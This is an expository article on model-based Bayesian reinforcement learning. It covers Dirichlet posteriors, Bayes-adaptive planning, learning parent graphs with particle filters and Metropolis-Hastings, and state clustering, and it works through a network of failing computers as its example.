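# Model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning: posterior sampling, online planning with sampled models, and the cost of unstructured representations

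## Learning an unknown decision problem from experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act repeatedly in an environment and receive a numerical reward after each action. The agent has to collect as much reward as possible over time without knowing beforehand how the environment will respond. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses its data to build a model of the environment and then plans with that model. In the Bayesian version, it keeps a probability distribution over all the models that could be true, starting from its designer's assumptions and revising the distribution as evidence comes in. Because the distribution represents the agent's uncertainty, the agent can weigh the reward it expects from an action against the information it would gain. Doing this exactly takes far too much computation, and most of the research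 since the 1960s has gone into approximations that need less.

### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition model $T$ and a reward function $R$. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$ and collects $R(s,a)$, and the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

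A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Comparing policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the standard choice is a discounted sum: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum the agent can expect from there on. The best achievable values, $V^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation:

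$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

An agent that knows $T$ can solve this equation by dynamic programming. It guesses the values, substitutes them into the right-hand side to get new values, and repeats until the values converge. This takes little computation compared with what comes later. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most $K$, the running time is of order $K^4$, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026).

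### A network of failing computers

The running example comes from Ross and Pineau (2008), *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains*, which took it from earlier planning research. An operator manages $n$ linked computers, each either running or failed. At each step, a running machine fails on its own with probability 1/30, and each failed neighbour causes it to fail with probability 1/10. A running machine with $N_F$ failed neighbours therefore stays up with probability $\frac{29}{30}(0.9)^{N_F}$, which is about 0.97 with no failed neighbours, 0.87 with one and 0.78 with two. A failed machine stays down until the operator reboots it.

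At each step, the operator can reboot one of the $n$ machines or do nothing, which gives $n+1$ actions. Each running machine adds 1 to the reward per step, a failed machine adds nothing, and a reboot subtracts 1. The discount factor is 0.95, and all machines start running.

For a single isolated machine the Bellman equation fits on the back of an envelope. If the operator reboots whenever the machine is down, then

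$$V(\text{up})=1+0.95\left[\tfrac{29}{30}V(\text{up})+\tfrac{1}{30}V(\text{down})\right],\qquad V(\text{down})=-1+0.95\,V(\text{up}),$$

which gives about 18.8 for a running machine and 16.8 for a failed one. Never rebooting would cut these to 12.2 and 0, so the reboot is well worth its price. Larger networks are harder because failures spread and the operator can repair only one machine at a time. Which one to repair first depends on the wiring and on what else is down, and ten machines already have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ joint states.

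The calculations above took $T$ as given, but Ross and Pineau's agent does not know it. The agent starts out knowing the reward rules. It also knows that a reboot always works and affects no other machine, and that influence between neighbours runs both ways. It does not know how the machines are connected or how likely they are to fail, and must learn both by watching machines fail.

### Why a single best estimate is not enough

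The obvious approach is to estimate each probability from the observed frequencies, solve the resulting MDP as though the estimates were correct, act, and re-estimate. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) found that virtually all model-based methods of their day kept such a point estimate and so ignored the agent's uncertainty.

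Relying on observed frequencies can fail even with two options. Duff and Barto (1996), in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe a decision-maker who has two biased coins and twenty flips and wants as many heads as possible. Suppose the decision-maker always flips the coin with the higher observed frequency of heads. If the first flip of coin A comes up heads and the first flip of coin B comes up tails, the frequencies are 1 and 0. A's frequency will drop as tails arrive, but it can never reach 0. Every remaining flip therefore goes to A, even if B in fact lands heads nine times out of ten.

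Duff and Barto trace the complaint to a 1965 MIT report, which noted that nothing in the method forces an agent to try policies that looked bad at first. The same problem occurs in larger problems, where *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) describes learning as getting "stuck" in a sub-optimal policy. It can be worse there, because a neglected action may be the only way into a region of states.

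An agent can also explore too much, giving up reward it could have had by continuing to investigate unfamiliar parts of its environment. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) still lists this exploration-exploitation trade-off among the field's crucial open problems. The common remedy is to take a random action now and then. This keeps the agent trying every option, but someone has to choose the rate, and the random actions are as likely to go to well-understood options as to uncertain ones.

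The computer network problem requires fairly little deliberate exploration. Whatever the policy, every running machine that the operator leaves alone gives the agent an observation at each step, so the agent learns a good deal about failures without seeking them out. The example is therefore a better test of how quickly a method learns a large transition model than of how well it explores.

### Prior, posterior and Dirichlet counts

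The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a probability distribution over transition models before any data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution given the data so far. It multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the results to sum to one.

For environments with finitely many states there is a convenient form for both. Suppose an action has $m$ possible outcomes with unknown probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$. A Dirichlet distribution over those probabilities has density

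$$f(p\mid\phi)\propto\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i^{\phi_i-1},$$

where the numbers $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ are its counts. The expected probability of outcome $i$ is its share of the total, $\phi_i/\sum_j\phi_j$. When outcome $i$ occurs, the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with $\phi_i$ larger by one.

Suppose a running machine with no failed neighbours has an unknown probability $p$ of failing at each step. The prior assigns a count of 1 to "stays up" and 1 to "fails", which *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes as a common choice in the absence of prior information. These counts make every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, with mean 1/2. If the machine then stays up for one step, which has probability $1-p$, the posterior density is proportional to $1-p$. Rescaled, the density is $2(1-p)$,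 and its mean is $\int_0^1 2p(1-p)\,dp=1/3$. Updating the counts from (1, 1) to (2, 1) gives the same expected failure probability, 1/(2+1), without calculus.

| Observation | Counts (stays up, fails) | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| stays up | (2, 1) | 1/3 |
| stays up | (3, 1) | 1/4 |
| fails | (3, 2) | 2/5 |

After thirty such steps with one failure, the counts are (30, 2). The expected failure probability is 0.063 with a standard deviation of 0.042, so the true value of 0.033 is within one standard deviation, but so are many other values. After three hundred steps with ten failures, the counts are (291, 11), the expected failure probability is 0.036 and the standard deviation is 0.011. The raw failure frequency is 1/30 in both cases, so a point estimate based on it would not show the difference in uncertainty.

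The starting counts matter while data are scarce. For an isolated machine, Ross and Pineau's prior sets each outcome's starting count to 1/4 instead of 1, so the same thirty steps give an expected failure probability of 0.041.

A complete transition model needs one set of counts for each state and action, or a more compact representation, such as a factored model in which each machine depends on only a few others. If these sets are independent under the prior, they are also independent under the posterior, as Dearden and colleagues proved. Updating the full distribution then takes essentially no more computation than updating a point estimate.

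### Planning over beliefs

Storing the uncertainty is the easy half. The agent also has to act on it, and here there is an old and rather elegant trick. Put the counts into the state. The agent cannot observe the true model, but it can always observe the current state $s$ of the environment and its own counts $\phi$. Together these make up its belief state, which many papers call a hyper-state. The MDP whose states are belief states is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, write its transition rule as

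$$P'(s',\phi'\mid s,\phi,a)=\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}\;\mathbb{1}\big[\phi'_{s,a,s'}=\phi_{s,a,s'}+1\big].$$

The fraction is the expected probability of moving to $s'$ under the current posterior. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the new counts are the old ones with the observed transition added, and 0 otherwise. For the machine with counts (3, 2), doing nothing leads with probability 3/5 to "running, with counts (4, 2)" and with probability 2/5 to "failed, with counts (3, 3)". No unknown quantity remains in the rule. The Bellman equation applies as before, with the fraction in place of $T$:

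$$V^*(s,\phi)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}V^*(s',\phi')\Big]$$

A policy that attains these values is Bayes-optimal. It needs no separate exploration rule, because the value of an action includes the value of the better-informed decisions that follow it. For example, suppose an agent has two flips and wants as many heads as possible. It knows that coin A lands heads 55% of the time, but it has never flipped coin B, whose prior counts of (1, 1) give an expected probability of heads of 0.5. An agent acting on its best estimates flips A twice and expects 1.10 heads. If the agent instead flips B first, it expects 0.5 heads from that flip. After heads, B's expected probability rises to 2/3 and the agent flips it again; after tails, the agent switches to A. The expected total is $0.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot0.55\approx1.108$. Flipping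 B first is therefore slightly better despite B's lower initial estimate, and the advantage is larger when more flips remain.

A Bayes-optimal agent can do worse than one that knows the true model. An agent that learned B's true bias before its first flip would expect about 1.30 heads, averaged over the prior. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) note in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the Bayes-optimal policy can never be expected to do better than the policy that is optimal for the true model. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown grip. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery the surface is, and loses time in the first race by doing so. Bayes-optimality is also relative to the prior. If the prior gives almost no weight to models like the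 true one, a Bayes-optimal agent can still perform badly for a long time.

The obstacle is the number of belief states. Each possible next state of the environment produces a different set of counts, so if every state can follow every other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that $|S|^t$ belief states are reachable after $t$ steps. The number grows slightly more slowly for the computer network, because failed machines stay failed. With ten machines and an operator who does nothing, the network can follow 1,024 different histories in one step, 59,049 in two and 1,048,576 in three. Those figures are for a single fixed plan, but a planner has to compare eleven actions at every step. It also has to look far ahead, because with a discount factor of 0.95 a reward twenty steps away still keeps more than a third of its value. Some histories lead to the same counts, so the planner can reuse calculations,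 which reduces the work but doesn't solve the problem.

Another way to see the difficulty is to treat the unknown model as a hidden part of the state, as Ross and Pineau do. The agent then faces a partially observable MDP and must plan from its history of observations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, which researchers call the "curse of history". Exact planning for partially observable MDPs is PSPACE-hard, so almost certainly no efficient general algorithm exists. This does not by itself settle the special case where only the transition model is hidden, but the same growth in histories makes that case computationally demanding too.

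Finding the optimal policy over states and beliefs is still intractable for most interesting problems, according to *VariBASed* (2026), which trains neural networks to approximate it. *EUBRL* (2025) recommends holding the belief fixed during planning and solving the single MDP built from the expected probabilities, a simpler method that it describes as often effective. In the two-coin example, this method picks coin A, repeating the certainty-equivalent mistake, so it needs an added incentive to explore.

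### From Martin to Duff

The idea of including the belief in the state is older than the term reinforcement learning in its present sense. Richard Bellman published it with Robert Kalaba in 1959 and developed it further in a 1961 book. In *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, Martin (1967) worked on computing solutions by successive approximation, looking one more step ahead each time. Van Hee (1978) reported that Martin's examples had been very time-consuming, even with only two states and two actions, and that later researchers regarded a problem with four states and two actions as moderate in size.

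Interest revived around 2000 with methods that approximated the exact solution in different ways. Dearden and colleagues drew several models from the posterior, solved each one, and used the spread of the solutions to estimate how much an agent would gain from what it learned by trying each action. They estimated this gain only one step ahead, so their method can miss information that becomes useful after several steps. Strens used a simpler method, in which the agent draws one model, follows that model's optimal policy for a whole trial, and then draws again. He reasoned that an agent must stick with a hypothesis for a while to test it properly. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, a dissertation on Bayes-adaptive MDPs, kept the full problem over belief states and approximated its solution using simulation and parameterised functions instead of an exhaustive table of values.

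Because of these compromises, the designer of an agent has to choose a model class, meaning the transition models the prior covers, and a way to update the posterior, which is trivial for Dirichlet counts but awkward when the wiring itself is uncertain. The designer also has to choose how many models to sample and how many steps ahead to plan, both of which trade accuracy against computing time. On a line of ten computers, Ross and Pineau kept ten sampled wirings and searched two steps deep, with five sampled next states for each action. Finally, the designer has to decide how to check the result. Ross and Pineau measured the reward collected and, separately, the distance between the learned and true next-state probabilities. The second measure is useful because an agent can earn good rewards with a poor model in a forgiving environment.

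## Choosing a model class and updating beliefs over it

Dirichlet counts are stored in a table whose structure the designer chooses before the agent starts acting. A table with a separate row for every joint state of the network can represent any dynamics, but most of its rows stay empty for a very long time. Tables structured around the network's connections fill much sooner, provided the designer has those connections right. An agent that has to learn the connections needs beliefs about graphs as well as probabilities, and exact updating is then no longer easy.

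### Six model classes

The flat table keeps a separate set of counts for each state-action pair. Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, call this the naive approach and attribute its wide use to its simple updates. The designer needs to know only the states and actions. But with ten machines, the table for the action "reboot nothing" has 1,024 rows, one for each joint state. Each row holds 1,024 probabilities that sum to one, so 1,023 of them are free, and the action has 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 unknown numbers. Each step adds one observation to one row, and because the prior treats the rows as independent, the estimates in the other 1,023 rows do not change. Seeing machine 3 fail while machine 9 is down therefore does not affect the agent's estimate of how likely machine 3 is to fail while machine 9 is up.

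The starting counts also distort the estimates. Suppose every next state starts with a count of 1. When all ten machines are running, the true probability that they all survive the next step is $(29/30)^{10}$, or 0.71. After 300 visits to that row, about 214 of which end with all ten still running, the estimate is only (1 + 214)/(1,024 + 300) = 0.16, because the 1,024 starting counts outweigh the 300 real observations.

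A factored model treats the state as a list of variables, here ten machines that are each up or down, and predicts each one separately:

$$T(s,a,s')=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P\big(s'_i\mid \text{values of } i\text{'s parents in } s,\;a\big)$$

The parents of machine $i$ are the current variables that its next value depends on, and the parent graph records them for every machine. In the complete-parent model, the baseline that Ross and Pineau call "Full Joint", every machine has all ten machines as parents. Each machine then has 1,024 rows with one free probability per row, so ten machines need 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 numbers. This is a hundred times smaller than the flat table, and each step provides ten observations instead of one. But the model assumes that the machines fail independently of each other given the current state. If two machines share a power supply that sometimes takes both down at once,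 this model can't represent that however much data it has, whereas a flat table could.

With the true wiring of the line, each end machine has two parents (itself and one neighbour) and so four rows. Each of the eight inner machines has three parents and eight rows, so the total is 2 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 72 rows. In the 13-machine tree, the root has three children, and each of those has three children. The root has four parents, each middle machine has five and each of the nine leaves has two, so the total is 16 + 3 × 32 + 9 × 4 = 148 rows, compared with 13 × 8,192 = 106,496 for the complete-parent model.

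A designer who knows which variables depend on which can give the agent that dependency graph. Otherwise, the agent can learn the graph from data, and the designer assumes only that a graph with few parents per variable exists. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2023) addresses the case in between, where the designer knows part of the graph. Its motivating example is medicine, where a physician can readily list some known dependencies among a patient's variables but would struggle to write down a probability distribution over patient models. The agent takes the listed dependencies as fixed and learns the rest.

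The table shrinks further if the designer knows that all machines are the same make, because a running machine's chance of failing then depends only on how many neighbours are down. On the line that number is 0, 1 or 2, and one more probability covers a machine that is already down, so four numbers replace 72. Such shared numbers are called "tied" parameters. Tying makes rows dependent on one another. Analyses of Bayesian agents often exclude such dependence for convenience, but Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the guarantee for posterior sampling, which draws one model and follows its best policy, holds under arbitrary correlations in the prior. If the designer suspects that some states behave alike but cannot say which, the agent can learn the grouping too, with a prior over clusters.

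| Model class | What the designer has to know | Unknown probabilities, 10-machine line | Unknown probabilities, 13-machine tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat table | States and actions | 1,047,552 | 67,100,672 |
| Complete-parent | State variables; independent failures given the current state | 10,240 | 106,496 |
| Learned parent graph | The same, and that a sparse graph probably fits | 72 once the graph is right, plus the graph | 148 once the graph is right, plus the graph |
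| Known parent graph | The wiring | 72 | 148 |
| Tied parameters | The wiring, and that all machines follow one rule | 4 | 6 |
| Clusters | A common set of outcomes that makes states comparable | One set per cluster | One set per cluster |

### Scoring a parent graph

An agent that learns the graph needs a joint posterior over the graph $G$ and the probabilities $\theta_G$ in its tables. The prior factors as $P(G)\,P(\theta_G\mid G)$.

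For $P(G)$, Ross and Pineau use a uniform distribution over graphs in which every machine is its own parent and all links run both ways. Ten machines form 45 pairs, each either linked or not, so there are $2^{45}$ possible graphs, about 35 trillion. Most are much denser than the true graph, a line with nine links whose tables have 72 rows in total. A graph drawn at random has 22.5 links and about 770 rows on average. A common alternative makes the probability of a graph proportional to $\beta^{\text{links}}$ for some $\beta$ below 1. With $\beta=1/4$, each pair has a one-in-five chance of being linked, so the expected number of links is nine.

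Given a graph, the counts update as before, one per machine per step. To compare graphs, the agent also needs the marginal likelihood $P(D\mid G)$, the probability of the data under the graph averaged over every way of filling its tables. Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (2013), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, set out the assumptions that give it in closed form. The agent observes every variable at every step, the dynamics do not change over time, rows are independent under the prior, and two graphs that give a machine the same parents also give it the same starting counts. Then

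$$P(D\mid G)=\prod_{i}\prod_{E}\frac{\Gamma(\phi_{i|E})}{\Gamma(\phi_{i|E}+N_{i|E})}\prod_{v}\frac{\Gamma(\phi_{i,v|E}+N_{i,v|E})}{\Gamma(\phi_{i,v|E})}$$

Here $i$ runs over machines, $E$ over the rows of that machine's table, and $v$ over the outcomes "up" and "down". The $\phi$ are starting counts and the $N$ are observed counts, and either symbol without $v$ is the row total. $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

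The formula equals the product of the graph's one-step-ahead forecasts, each using only the counts up to that step. It penalises needless links because they add rows. With equal starting counts, the first forecast in any new row gives each outcome probability ½, which lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability with natural logarithms). This can happen at most 72 times in the true graph, for a total of about 50 nats, but 10,240 times in the complete-parent model.

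### Keeping a few graphs with weights

Nobody can score 35 trillion graphs after every step. Ross and Pineau keep a small set of $K$ graphs, ten of them for the line, and treat it as a particle filter, a standard way to represent a distribution by a handful of weighted samples. The procedure has four parts:

1. Draw $K$ graphs from the prior, give each a weight of $1/K$ and its own starting counts.
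2. After a transition, multiply each graph's weight by the probability that its counts gave to what happened.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, $\eta$, and add the transition to every graph's counts.
4. Multiply a running total $L$, which starts at 1, by $\eta$. If $\ln L$ falls below a threshold, draw $K$ new graphs from the current posterior, recompute their counts from the full history, and reset the weights to $1/K$ and $L$ to 1.

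In symbols, the weight $p_j$ of graph $j$ changes to

$$p'_j=\frac{1}{\eta}\,p_j\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\phi^{\,j}_{i,s'_i|E}}{\sum_v\phi^{\,j}_{i,v|E}}$$

where each fraction is the expected probability of machine $i$'s observed next value.

A network of two machines illustrates the method. Each machine's only parent is itself in the graph with no link between them, while each has two parents in the graph that links them. Ross and Pineau give each outcome in a row a prior count of $2^{-(\text{parents}+1)}$, which is 1/4 in the unlinked graph and 1/8 in the linked one. Each graph starts with weight 0.5, and the operator reboots no machines.

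| Step | What happens | Forecast, unlinked | Forecast, linked | Weights afterwards (unlinked, linked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both stay up | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | both stay up | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.46, 0.54 |
| 3 | machine 1 fails, machine 2 stays up | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 4 | machine 1 stays down, machine 2 fails | 0.036 | 0.250 | 0.17, 0.83 |

For the last row, the unlinked graph has no relevant data on machine 1, so it gives "stays down" probability 1/2. Machine 2 has stayed up three times, so its counts are 13/4 and 1/4, and "fails" gets probability 1/14. The product is 1/28, or 0.036. The linked graph has no relevant data on either machine, because neither has yet been observed in its current combination of own state and neighbour's state, so its forecast is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. Then $\eta$ = 0.595 × 0.036 + 0.405 × 0.25 = 0.122, and the linked graph's new weight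 is 0.101/0.122 = 0.83.

The weights rightly favour the linked graph, since machine 2 did fail beside a failed neighbour, but they favour it too strongly. An agent that knew the true failure probabilities would compare 0.13 with 0.033 and find the evidence 3.9 to 1 for the link, whereas these weights are 4.8 to 1. The linked graph also gained weight in step 2, although nothing that happened then was evidence about a link.

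### How far one observation moves a row

Both oddities come from the starting counts. The rule $2^{-(\text{parents}+1)}$ shares out a fixed mass, one imaginary observation per machine, over all the rows of its table. The more parents a machine has, the less each row gets, and the more a single real observation dominates:

| Parents | Rows | Starting count per outcome | Probability of a repeat after one observation |
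|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/16 | 17/18 = 0.944 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/64 | 65/66 = 0.985 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/2,048 | 2,049/2,050 = 0.9995 |

If a machine fails on the first visit to a row, the complete-parent model predicts a 99.95% chance of failure on the next visit, even though the true probability may be 3%. If the machine stays up the second time, the log loss on that forecast is ln 2,050, or 7.6 nats, compared with 2.9 nats for a three-parent row. The most flexible model has the most confident prior, which is the opposite of what a cautious designer would want. The rule also applies to Ross and Pineau's unstructured baseline, so part of that baseline's measured error may come from its starting counts rather than its size.

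They chose the rule to satisfy a principle called likelihood equivalence. In an ordinary Bayesian network, where arrows connect variables at a single moment, different graphs can encode the same independence assumptions, and it seems reasonable to give those graphs the same score. Heckerman and colleagues argue that this requirement applies to networks that record only independence, and that graphs of cause and effect need not meet it. In a parent graph, every arrow runs from the present to the next step and no two graphs make the same assumptions, so the principle imposes no constraint. The designer can therefore start every row at (1, 1), as Mutti and colleagues do. One observation then raises a row's probability for the observed outcome to 2/3, however many parents the variable has. In the two-machine example, step 2 would leave the weights equal and the final evidence for the link would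 be 2.5 to 1, which errs on the side of caution.

Changing the total mass while keeping the sharing rule does not help much. Doubling it to two imaginary observations moves the ten-parent figure only from 0.9995 to 0.9990. But changing the mass can change which graph scores best. In *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2012) searched exactly for the best-scoring graph on 20 standard data sets at many settings of this mass. On a yeast data set with nine variables and 1,484 records, varying the mass produced best graphs with every possible number of arrows, from 0 to 36. The extremes took absurd settings, but on a breast cancer data set masses of 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 gave three different best graphs, with 12, 13 and 14 arrows. *Learning networks determined by the ratio of prior and data* (2012) describes the pattern behind the extremes, in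 which deleting arrows improves the score as the mass goes to zero, and the best graph approaches a complete one as the mass goes to infinity.

These studies looked for a single best graph. Averaging over ten graphs reduces the problem, and a designer can check what remains by recomputing the posterior with a different prior mass and seeing whether the links stay the same.

### Replacing the graphs

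Reweighting can only shift probability among the graphs already in the set. A graph drawn from Ross and Pineau's uniform prior is wrong on an average of 22.5 of the 45 pairs, and the best of ten draws is usually wrong on about 17. Steps 1 to 3 would weight the ten graphs correctly relative to one another, but all ten would still be bad.

Resampling therefore does most of the learning about structure. Ross and Pineau use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits graphs in proportion to their posterior probability. From the current graph $G$, the walk proposes a neighbouring graph $G'$ and moves there with probability

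$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{P(D\mid G')\,P(G')\,q(G\mid G')}{P(D\mid G)\,P(G)\,q(G'\mid G)}\right\}$$

where $q(G'\mid G)$ is the probability of proposing $G'$ from $G$. In the network problem a proposal picks one pair of machines and adds or removes their link. The uniform prior and the symmetric proposals cancel, leaving the ratio of marginal likelihoods, and a flipped link affects only the tables of two machines. In the two-machine example the four steps have probability 0.00056 under the unlinked graph and 0.00266 under the linked one. A proposal to add the link always succeeds; one to remove it succeeds 21% of the time. In the long run the walk spends 83% of its time at the linked graph, the same figure as the particle weight.

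The effect of omitting this step is clearest in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where the agent cannot see the full state. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) give each particle a guess at the hidden state as well as a graph and counts. One of their tests has two doors, one hiding a tiger (reward −100) and the other gold (+10). The agent can listen before choosing, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The state also includes seven irrelevant on/off features. The agent does not know which of the eight features affect what it hears, so half of the initial graphs leave out the tiger's location as an influence on what it hears.

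Most runs without resampling did about as well as the others, but occasionally every particle ended up with a graph that lacked the tiger's location. Under such a graph listening is worthless, so the agent opened doors at random and averaged −45. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato ran a version of this test with 1,024 particles in *Efficient Exploitation of Factored Domains in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*. Average returns started to fall after 75 episodes, because each reweighting removed some of the remaining variety among the particles and nothing restored it.

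Their repair alternates between sampling hidden states and sampling graphs. Given a graph and its counts, it draws a sequence of hidden states consistent with everything the agent has observed. That sequence completes the data, so a Metropolis-Hastings step can then propose a new graph and recompute the counts. The computation grows with the length of the history, so Katt and colleagues run the repair only when the likelihood crosses a threshold.

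Some problems can be solved without a random walk. Mutti and colleagues observe that when arrows run only from the present to the next step, no choice of parents can create a cycle, so each variable's parents can have a separate posterior. If a machine on the line is known to depend on itself, there are $2^9=512$ possible sets of other parents, or 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 if the designer also knows that no machine has more than two neighbours. The agent can keep a weight for each set and, at every step, multiply it by the count of the observed outcome divided by the row total. This gives the exact posterior with 460 weights for ten machines, or 5,120 without the limit on neighbours.

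This gives up the knowledge that links run both ways, so evidence that machine 3 depends on machine 4 no longer counts as evidence that 4 depends on 3. A designer can keep that knowledge by storing the 5,120 marginal likelihoods in a lookup table and using them in the random walk over symmetric graphs. Each proposal then takes four lookups instead of a pass through the history.

### A resampling threshold that works like a clock

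The trigger for all this deserves a closer look. Ross and Pineau resample on the line whenever $\ln L$ drops below −100, on the reasoning that a low likelihood means a poor set of graphs. But $L$ is a product of probabilities and shrinks however good the model is. A machine that fails with probability 1/30 costs even a perfect model

$$\tfrac{1}{30}\ln 30+\tfrac{29}{30}\ln\tfrac{30}{29}\approx 0.146\text{ nats}$$

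per step on average. Ten running machines cost 1.46 nats, so a set of perfect models reaches −100 after about 70 steps. The tree has 13 machines and a threshold of −150, which gives about 79 steps, and a third network, with 12 machines and a threshold of −120, comes out at 68. Over runs of 1,500 steps, each experiment would resample some twenty times whether or not its graphs were any good.

The threshold is harmless as a timer, and an agent with ten graphs probably needs regular resampling, but it barely works as a test of model quality. If a graph leaves out a real link between two machines, its log-likelihood falls by an extra 0.085 nats on average at each step when one of them is down and the other is running. Over the same 70 steps, chance alone moves the total by about 16 nats either way. The threshold also doesn't carry over to problems of other sizes. With 700 machines, even a perfect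 model would trip it at nearly every step, and the agent would have to recount the full history each time. Katt and colleagues set theirs at −10 for the tiger problem, where each listen lowers a perfect model's log-likelihood by at least 0.42 nats, so it trips within about 24 listens on average.

Two other signals would work better. One is how unevenly the weights are spread across the graphs, often measured in particle filtering as $1/\sum_j p_j^2$. This equals $K$ when all graphs have equal weight and 1 when a single graph has all of it. The other is a short run of the random walk. If its proposals keep finding graphs with much higher marginal likelihood, the current set is out of date. Both signals compare graphs on the same data, so the effect of which machines happened to fail largely cancels.

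### Clusters of states

Parent graphs reduce the data needed for learning by ignoring irrelevant variables, and clustering does so by pooling states that behave alike. Clustering works even when the state cannot be factored into variables.

The standard test is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, but with probability 0.2 the agent slips and the two effects swap. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) compares three hand-made priors on this problem. "Full" is a flat table with 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 unknown numbers, "Semi" has one unknown slip probability for each action, and "Tied" has a single slip probability shared by both actions. The paper then adds a prior under which the agent infers from the data which parameters are shared.

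Its main ingredient is the Chinese restaurant process, a distribution over ways to divide items into groups without fixing the number of groups. The name comes from a picture of customers choosing tables. States arrive one at a time. Each joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of states already in it, or opens a new one with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the value used on the chain, the prior probability that all five states share one cluster is

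$$\tfrac{1}{1.5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{2.5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{3.5}\cdot\tfrac{4}{4.5}\approx 0.41,$$

and the probability that all five stand alone is about 0.001. So the prior leans strongly towards sharing but excludes nothing.

Every cluster has one Dirichlet distribution for each action, over outcomes that mean the same thing in every state: "one step forward" and "back to the start", for instance, and not "state 4". The agent has to infer which states go together, and for this Asmuth and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed:

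1. Take one state out of its cluster.
2. For each existing cluster, multiply the number of states in it by the probability of this state's record given the cluster's pooled record.
3. For a new cluster, multiply $\alpha$ by the probability of the record under the starting counts alone.
4. Draw the state's new cluster in proportion to these numbers, and go on to the next state.
5. After enough sweeps through all the states, draw transition probabilities for each cluster and action from a Dirichlet distribution with the pooled counts.

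Suppose the other four states form a single cluster with 30 forward moves and 8 returns under the first action, and the fifth state has 2 forward moves and 5 returns. With starting counts of (1, 1), the fifth state's record has probability 0.00057 if it belongs to the cluster and 0.00595 if it stands alone. The data favour separation by about ten to one, but the prior favours joining by 4 to 0.5, or eight to one. The posterior probability is therefore 57% for a new cluster and 43% for the old one. After seven observations the sampler will keep switching between the two, as it should, so some sampled models will have one cluster and others two.

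Sampling models this way is slow. On the chain, Asmuth and colleagues discarded the first 500 sweeps each time they needed models, then kept one sample every 50 sweeps. In a 6×6 maze, where the walls around a cell determine how reliably each move succeeds, they obtained roughly one sample every ten seconds. Their agent draws a new batch of up to ten models each time a state-action pair reaches a set number of visits. With 36 cells and four actions, that could require 1,440 samples, or four hours, if every pair reached that number. Sampling from a flat table is almost instant. Asmuth and colleagues note that sampling can run in parallel, which helps when using more processors is preferable to making mistakes in the environment.

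The sampled models used around ten clusters for the maze. They grouped often-visited cells perfectly by wall shape, and rarely visited cells more haphazardly. The list of outcomes also introduced some unnoticed knowledge by allowing only moves to adjacent cells. This put a lower bound on the number of steps from any cell to the goal, so the agent could disregard long routes once it had found a short one.

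### When the sampler or the prior has gone wrong

A random walk over graphs gives correct answers only if it runs long enough to mix, meaning that the graphs it visits no longer depend on the starting graph. *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (2013) explains that mixing can take so long because a small change to a network can change its score enormously, and that the gap between this sampler and a smoother alternative widens as the data grow. In the computer network, suppose the walk has linked machine 3 to 5 when the real link is 3 to 4. To correct this by single flips, it must pass through a graph with both links or neither. After 100 informative steps, the wrong intermediate graph may score 8.5 nats worse, and the walk will accept such a move about once in 5,000 proposals.

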